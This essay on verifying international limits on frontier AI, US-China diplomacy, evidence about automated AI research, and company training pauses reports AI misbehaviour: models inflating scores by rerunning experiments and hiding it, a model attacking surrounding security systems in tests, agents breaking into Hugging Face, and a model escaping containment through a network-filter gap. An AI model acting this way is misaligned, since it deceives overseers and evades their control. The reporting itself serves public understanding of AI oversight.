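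Governments could also declare their data centres and let inspectors in. Inspections would show whether a declared site matched its description, but a country that meant to cheat would probably use a site it hadn't declared. Scher and colleagues therefore include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand to see a suspicious site. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. They also concede that verification could leak sensitive information. This is a serious drawback because a data centre may hold a company's model weights, its customers' secrets, and perhaps a government's military work.

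Metering would reduce the need for visits. A tamper-resistant mechanism on each chip would record how the chip was used, and could distinguish training a new model from using an existing one. Scher and colleagues prefer metering in the long run because finer control would let people use more chips for harmless purposes. However, they say the members of an agreement would work to develop it, so an agreement signed now would have to begin with inspectors.

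A meter can measure the amount of computation but not how capable the resulting model is. A developer might split a large run into smaller ones, each under the limit. The chip's owner has physical possession of it and plenty of time to tamper with it. Each government would also have to trust a device that its rival may have designed. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Beijing would presumably want at least to help design any meter it accepted.

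Whistleblowers can reveal things that monitoring hardware can't, such as a project's purpose or a hidden site. They may also be the only practical way to discover banned research into better training methods, which can require few chips and a handful of people. But inspectors can't conclude anything from a lack of reports, especially in a country that imprisons people for leaking secrets. Whistleblowing will also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

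These methods form a layered defence against cheating, but a government could undermine several layers at once by falsifying its chip records, delaying inspectors and threatening its scientists. Scher and colleagues partly address this by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to gather information, since neither country can easily falsify the other's satellite images.

Scher and colleagues believe that their whole proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. This is plausible for large clusters, provided that inspectors could stand next to the chips, but much less convincing for the research bans. They also warn that verification may become harder with delay, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. Brakel's request that governments invest in hardware verification before there is a deal therefore makes sense even for people who don't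 yet want one.

### Missiles, reactors and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Favaro and Clark give as their example of successful verification in Anthropic's June post, was easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 by 1991, while inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each country. The treaty banned the whole class, so a single missile of the wrong type would have proved a violation. Nearly every AI proposal would keep chips legal, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones.

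Favaro and Clark somewhat overstate the contrast between training runs and missile silos for the largest runs. Silos are unusually easy to find, and many of the missiles that the 1987 treaty eliminated travelled on trucks, which are surely easier to hide than an 81-megawatt data centre. A developer can hide a small run well, or the purpose of a large one. Favaro and Clark's point about general-purpose equipment is more serious, because a country has a good commercial reason to own every chip that a secret project would need.

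Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison for that reason. Reactor fuel is legal, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track it so that nobody can secretly turn it into a bomb. Chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and countable. But inspectors in Iraq visited the declared sites through the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity, which an AI agreement would need from the beginning.

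The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. A laboratory that can make vaccines can often make weapons too, and the convention has no inspection system. After it came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union secretly expanded an enormous weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Fourteen years is far too long to wait for an insider to expose cheating if an AI project could finish in one or two.

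Even good evidence doesn't settle a dispute quickly. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty. Russia denied it, and the argument continued until the United States withdrew in 2019. AI developers would release several generations of models during a five-year dispute.

The nuclear comparison is more encouraging on politics. At the UN in September, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that Cold War rivals had recognised that they had to manage a shared existential risk, and that AI requires a similar response. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that an assembly in Rome in July treated the two races together. Washington and Moscow negotiated the 1987 treaty without trusting each other, and both gained from it. But they had been discussing limits on nuclear weapons since 1969, and Favaro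 and Clark point out that AI probably doesn't allow that much time.

### Why limits on computation wear out

A kilogram of plutonium is no more powerful than it was in 1945, but a given amount of computation produces a better model every year. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, closing the 500-fold gap between MIRI's limit and the largest runs would take

log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

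After that, a developer could match one of today's largest models without exceeding the limit. Cheating would also be easier, because work that now takes 58,000 chips and a town's worth of electricity would take about 116 chips, and satellites and electricity records would no longer reveal it.

A freeze on computation would still gain time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computation in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold and efficiency improves threefold, the combined improvement is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. Freezing computation would leave only the threefold part. Progress that would otherwise take five years would then take

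5 × (log 13.5 ÷ log 3) ≈ 11.8 years.

That is nearly seven extra years, a long time in this field. The estimate could be too low, because researchers discover many improvements through large experiments, which a freeze would prevent. It could also be too high if AI systems began to find improvements on their own.

Negotiators can respond by lowering the limit regularly or by restricting research, which is the hardest activity to verify. Either way, the system would need to improve every year just to stay as effective as it was at the start.

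### Why each country may keep racing

Even if inspectors could do all this reasonably well, each government would still have to prefer an agreement to a race. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. The same reasoning applies to countries.

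Higher numbers in the table are better results. The first number in each pair is for the United States and the second is for China. The numbers are illustrative, and at first only their ranking matters.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

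Verification changes this because a cheater might get caught. Suppose that the countries have agreed to slow, and that the discovery of cheating restarts the race before the cheater has gained anything, so both get 2. If the chance of detection is p, a cheater can expect

4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 4 − 2p.

This is less than 3 whenever p is above one half, so verification doesn't have to be very good. If sanctions reduced a caught cheater's result from 2 to 1, a detection rate above one third would be enough.

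Reducing the gain from cheating helps even more. Suppose chip tracking limited any secret project to a small cluster, so that successful cheating was worth only 3.25. A cheater's expected payoff would then be 3.25 − 1.25p, and a one-in-five chance of detection would remove the advantage even without sanctions. This is a good reason to track chips even if some escape tracking.

The calculation depends on detecting cheating early. Catching a secret project would accomplish little if it had already produced a decisive advantage. Rivals can usually punish cheating later, but rapid AI self-improvement might leave the victim no chance to respond.

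The numbers also depend on what a government believes about the danger. If it thought that a superintelligence built in a hurry might escape everyone's control, it might value winning the race alone at only 2.5. It would then have no reason to cheat as long as its rival slowed, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. Such a government mainly needs reassurance that its rival will slow down too. MIRI goes further and thinks that nobody would benefit from winning.

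A government could also believe that AI will bring economic growth and isn't dangerous. It would then prefer both countries racing to both slowing down, so no inspection system would persuade it to join an agreement. Martin shows why this view is tempting in Washington. He cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a slowdown by a few companies could hurt the entire economy.

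### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's public statements fit this last case. After Amodei's essay in September, he called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). On 22 September, the day before Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, he told the UN General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme" and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

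Trump did not reject all control of AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports his promise that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Roytburg adds that Trump had claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that his administration had already held up the release of one of Anthropic's models. The American government is therefore willing to restrain particular companies but objects to sharing that power with anyone else. That objection is a problem for the employees who had asked Washington in July to back international tools for pacing.

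China's official position is more favourable to international institutions, but its foreign ministry's dismissal of the September warnings suggested that it is no more open to a slowdown. In 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports work through the UN and opposes technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a possible headquarters in Shanghai. Access to AI is a main concern in both proposals, and neither would limit the size of a training run.

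The two governments also disagree about where to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes summits including a G7 meeting with AI executives in France and the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva, which was open to all 193 member states. The governments were still divided in November, when their leaders took opposite positions on global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

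The US and China have made more progress in private. They signed nothing on AI after talks in May (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the working groups important.

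Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the two governments have yet to publish details that would show what an agreement on "minimum guardrails" covers.

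These promises are near the bottom of Amodei's ladder of agreements, which starts with bans on narrow uses. They are useful because an incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. But an outsider would find it almost impossible to verify that a person had made a particular military decision, and nothing the leaders are known to have agreed to would delay a new model.

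### The September call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and names the 22 signatories. They come from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland, its president and prime minister. Most are heads of state or government, and three are foreign ministers. Slightly more than half of the countries are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

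News reports gave different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. Other leaders could still endorse the call, so the number may have grown between reports.

The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
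- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

None of this is binding. The call describes tests as mandatory but doesn't create a law requiring them, and it doesn't ask developers to slow down. An institution that can "convene states" after a threshold is crossed might do no more than hold a meeting. Still, the call puts verification on the agenda of 20 governments, and it cites recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computers.

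The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. No signatory governs a country with a leading frontier developer, but some have influence over hardware. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines, and the Emirates is building very large data centres. If these governments wanted to do more than appeal to others, they could start by helping to build the chip register.

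On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

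The G20 is a promising place to try this because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block anything that looked like a globalist scheme or a technological barrier. Its declarations are political promises, which countries can break without legal consequences. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so for now Britain isn't binding itself either. Britain's first partner may be Norway. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, the two countries pledge to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance.

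| Who | What they want or have agreed | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| US administration | American leadership, with oversight through the Department of Justice | Domestic law |
| China | UN-centred cooperation and a new international organisation | Nothing on the pace of development |
| United States and China together | An incident channel, talks, and humans in military decisions | Political promises |
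| 22 leaders in September | Testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | Nothing |
| Britain | A G20 compact on oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Nothing yet; negotiations are still to come |

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The usual objection to all these plans is that China would overtake any country that slowed down. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month American lead gives this objection some support. If each wait delayed progress by its full length and Chinese developers didn't wait at all, two or three of the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law could use up that lead. It would take about 13 of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits to do the same.

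Catching up with the leader is easier than overtaking it, however. A follower can read the leader's papers, study its products and avoid its mistakes, but these advantages shrink as the gap closes. The six-month estimate is therefore good evidence that China could catch up, but weaker evidence that it would then move ahead at the same speed. The United States and its allies also have far more advanced chips, which may matter more to the next generation of models than a few months' delay.

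The objection applies mainly to slowing down alone. Almost all the proposals for international agreements would require China to slow down too, so their critics need to show that China would refuse or cheat. China might do either, but it could make the same complaint about the United States, which has more data centres in which to hide a training run and a president who publicly rejects international oversight.

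A harder problem is that the United States and China would want different limits. If an agreement slowed both by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead and China would have to accept second place. If it stopped both well below today's frontier, as MIRI suggests, the United States would lose its lead. Each government can therefore support a slowdown in principle and still reject the other's version.

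American chip policy makes a compromise more difficult. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again around the November summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think this could test the improved relationship. The controls probably help preserve the American lead, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors would find it much harder to track chips from Chinese factories than chips from TSMC. Negotiators could instead offer to sell China more chips if inspectors could monitor them. China would get more computing power and the United States would learn how China used it, but the United States would give up some of the advantage that the controls are meant to protect.

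## Why do some researchers reject the case for a coordinated slowdown?

Most people who worry about China taking the lead accept that a slowdown could help if everyone joined it. Other critics would oppose even a universal slowdown. Some think AI is nowhere near improving itself without human help. Some would rather prepare society for harm than restrict development, and others fear that joint limits would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

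### Is runaway self-improvement near?

Critics raised the first of these objections almost immediately after Anthropic's June post on recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought the company's evidence showed AI was helpful but not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

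Giansiracusa and Riedl made these comments before the Hugging Face break-in, and before Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published most of their measurements of automated research. One of Giansiracusa's predictions already looks less likely to hold. He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one, and in September Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. But a post doesn't commit Musk to anything, so Giansiracusa may still be right about what Musk will do.

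He was also right to be wary of Anthropic's figures on code. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR helps to explain why. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects and would merge only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests they now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before.

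The June post also contains better evidence. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, though their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

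In both cases, people chose the problem and gave Claude a score to improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI can do as well at research where nobody can immediately tell whether an idea is working. They and their colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them.

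In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain where two AI agents went wrong. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never really changed course. When their own AI reviewers found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

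Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both problems, and also that they are known for taking a side in this debate. Some of the failures may come from the software that managed the agents' time and budget, which developers could improve without building a better model.

### Epoch's test of invention

Epoch AI got a similar result in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two models to invent a new way to improve an AI model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. Epoch compared the models' methods with a recent one invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper describing the human method.

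OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Epoch's full report gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%, which Owen and Bye describe as a failure to improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, although their own reasoning showed that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short, so carrying out a good idea was also a problem.

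This is strong evidence that these models could not replace a good research team, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher, because Epoch compared them with one successful paper that many capable people with the same budget might have failed to match. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but they also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

### What the companies' figures measure

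At first sight, these tests seem to contradict Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, and OpenAI's September report that its research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday.

Anthropic's 26% figure is the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages into categories. One Claude model investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and another rated the AI's role from zero (no involvement) to five (complete autonomy). Claude "leads" at level four, where it does most of a task from general instructions and a person only supervises. No task reached level five, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

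OpenAI's figure is a measure of running time. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company adds up the hours that its researchers' agents run and divides them into eight-hour days. For each eight-hour day that a person works, the agents run for

3.1 × 8 ≈ 25 hours.

Kahn described this as three days of research output, but OpenAI didn't measure output. An agent that took twice as long to do the same job would raise the figure. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

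| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's test | The gain from a method that an AI invents alone, compared with a human method | 15% and 2% | The help that AI gives to human researchers |
| Anthropic's estimate | The share of work that Claude leads under supervision | 26% | The value of the work |
| OpenAI's figure | Hours that agents run for each hour that people work | 3.1 | What the agents achieve |

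All three results can therefore be true. Claude could lead a quarter of a company's tasks while people still chose the experiments, noticed when a result was too good to be true and decided what to try next. Epoch's test removed those people.

### Why speed matters without autonomy

AI can also speed up research considerably without replacing the researchers. Suppose that the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now take none. Research would go

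1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. If AI also helped people do the remaining work one and a half times as fast, the total would be 1.5 ÷ 0.74, or about twice the original speed.

The same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, is one of the sceptics' best arguments. However fast AI gets at some tasks, the remaining tasks limit the overall speed of research. If AI did half of the work a hundred times faster, research would go only about twice as fast. AI as Normal Technology therefore expects fast progress on tasks that are easy to check, such as making AI systems more efficient, but not an explosion. But the limit depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If AI did 95% of the work a hundred times faster, research would go about 17 times as fast.

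Anthropic had replied in June that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It argued that Claude lets each person direct far more work even if Claude lacks good research judgement. Anthropic's evidence that Claude's judgement is improving is thin. The company looked at moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice was good, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time.

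METR published the best outside evidence on this question in November, after working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

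The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

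A small METR experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), points the same way. METR randomly assigned people a model to help them make a training script run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. People therefore worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer generation of Claude, but again on a task with a clear score.

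Both sides can find support in METR's work. Globaia's summary of the assessment stresses that AI mostly helps researchers and can't yet make very important contributions to training by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's automation figures and finds Claude close to full automation by the end of 2027. Todd's projection extends the trend a long way from its start at under 1% in February, especially when no task has yet reached the top level.

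Other signs are mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Google reports in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has reached neither of the company's thresholds for automated research, and the forecaster FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that neither of these leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

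The sceptics therefore have good reason to say that AI can't yet run AI research alone. Giansiracusa's claim in June that there is no cause for concern is much harder to defend. Amodei's argument for a speed limit depends on AI research getting faster, which can happen while people remain in charge. A later date for full automation also weakens the case for slowing down today more than it weakens the case for building verification tools, which could take years.

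### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors may make sudden advances, but companies, hospitals and governments take years or decades to reorganise their work around them. They think AI becomes dangerous mainly when people put it in control of important things, and that this will usually happen slowly enough for institutions to respond.

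They would therefore put most of the protection where people use AI, instead of relying on the model. Their standard example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether it comes from a salesperson or a thief, and a model trained to refuse all such requests would be useless. An email provider can see who sent the message and where its links lead, a browser can block a fake website, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment.

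These researchers favour guarding against a misbehaving AI system with methods that engineers already use for other software and machinery. An organisation can give the system only the permissions it needs, keep records of what it does and install automatic cut-offs. Together, these measures form a layered defence that is mostly outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject central limits on who may develop powerful AI, partly because the falling cost of reaching a given capability makes such limits hard to enforce. They take this trend as a reason to prepare for a world in which many people have the technology, while MIRI's drafters use it to argue for restricting research as well as computation.

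The other reason is that limits can make society more fragile. If limits leave everyone dependent on two or three companies' models, a single flaw can affect hospitals, banks and power stations at once. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. A larger number of independent systems could contain the damage if they didn't all share the same weaknesses.

This is a good argument when the harms are ones that society can survive and learn from. It also fits part of what happened in July, since better security at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents even after every safeguard at OpenAI had failed. But Hugging Face's defences failed too, even though it is a technology company, and a small hospital would probably do worse.

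Building resilience also takes time. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of an Anthropic project called Glasswing. Defenders now have more trouble fixing flaws than finding them, because people still have to test each fix and install it on machines that are in use. If AI progress doubles in speed but this work doesn't speed up to match, attackers will get more powerful tools before the repairs are finished.

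A slowdown could give people more time to build resilience, so resilience and restriction don't have to compete. OpenAI's June blueprint includes both. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, the blueprint's three main proposals are federal rules, a stronger testing body, and a national resilience strategy for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor could support the resilience strategy and still object to a body that decides how capable AI may become.

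Their opposition to drastic limits also depends on their forecast. In late 2025, they wrote an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues listing points of agreement between the two sides, including that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The essay on their experiment still predicts no explosion, but the experiment preceded METR's November assessment. They plan to repeat it regularly, which would show whether the agents' poor judgement is a lasting limit or one that the next models overcome.

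### Market power and open models

Other researchers care less about how fast AI is improving than about who would control it under an agreement. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing would give a few people full access to powerful models and leave the majority without it. The companies and agencies with access would become an obvious target for anyone who wanted power. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious research so that regulators would drive open models out of existence.

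Howard and LeCun wrote before Amodei and OpenAI published their plans for pacing, so they were objecting to earlier ideas. More recently, Luke Drago of Thinking Machines raised a similar worry about concentrated power in his comment on the July statement. He also signed the statement, so he seems to want the world to be able to slow down but to distrust many of the ways of organising a slowdown.

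OpenAI denies that its rules would have this effect. Lehane writes that they should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, and not to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He says safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost, control and speed. He also argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now set most of their own rules.

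The claim about a handful of laboratories is plausible today, since the Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. But OpenAI wants rules that depend on a model's capabilities, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls over time. At the rate MIRI's drafters cite, in four years matching one of today's frontier models would take about an eightieth of the computation it takes now, which many small companies might be able to afford. Regulators would then have to extend the rules to those companies or raise the threshold and let dangerous capabilities go unchecked.

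Open models face this problem most directly. Lehane himself expects them to get closer to today's frontier. Once an open model could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule requiring monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model would effectively ban releasing its weights, even if the law never mentioned open models. Defenders of open models can rightly reply that openness has safety benefits, because outside researchers can examine a model without the developer's permission. But this helps more with finding flaws than with fixing them in copies people have already downloaded.

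Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its design. Amodei's waiting period applies to a developer whose new model advances the frontier, so the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up, which would make the market more competitive. Audits and embedded evaluators could have the opposite effect if they cost a new company nearly as much as an established one. A cap on capability could help or hurt the leaders. It would let followers catch up, but customers would then have less reason to leave the companies they already use.

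Large companies could also gain by helping to write the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that OpenAI's blueprint leaves CAISI to develop one with the companies it will assess. Those companies have the relevant data and expertise, so excluding them would be a mistake, but they also have an interest in tests that their own models pass. The institute suggests that with so few laboratories to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI has in mind.

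Lehane's argument about power answers only part of Drago's worry. Public rules could stop five companies from governing themselves, but the same five could still own the most powerful technology in the world. An authority strong enough to stop them would also tempt a government that wanted to control AI for itself. A transparent authority with narrow powers and a court to review its decisions would be less dangerous but slower to act in an emergency.

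## Have the companies acted on what they have said?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access. Over those months, the leading developers kept releasing stronger models at least as fast as before, and none announced an agreement with a rival to slow down.

### OpenAI's first pause

Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes two longer stoppages. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models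 it meant to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

Another reason besides the break-in was OpenAI's early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. In this case the company followed its published policy.

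OpenAI's pause was narrower than some headlines implied. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that it covered "some aspects" of training, and that smaller runs continued afterwards under stricter controls. OpenAI didn't mention stopping pretraining, although Pachocki believes pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If it paused the run when it disclosed the break-in, the pause lasted a little over five weeks. OpenAI justified the restart by saying it now had stronger isolation, wider monitoring and higher standards for alignment. It wrote these requirements and decided for itself that it had met them.

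To test Astra's alignment, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried. But on 9 September, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified how this test related to Astra's training, which matters because a model that has practised on similar situations may pass without becoming safer elsewhere.

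The new safeguards do cost OpenAI something. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, so the same chips can do only

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

as much monitored work as before. Customers noticed much less. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying in August that OpenAI still expected to ship "great new models soon" and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI published Astra's system card six days after the large run restarted.

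### The second pause

In September an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the system that filters internet address look-ups and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and a member of staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

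A month earlier, OpenAI had set out how staff should respond to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The alert came quickly enough, but the response took about five times the 30-minute limit. By November, OpenAI said that staff could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, which would be a great improvement if it works in a real emergency.

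OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

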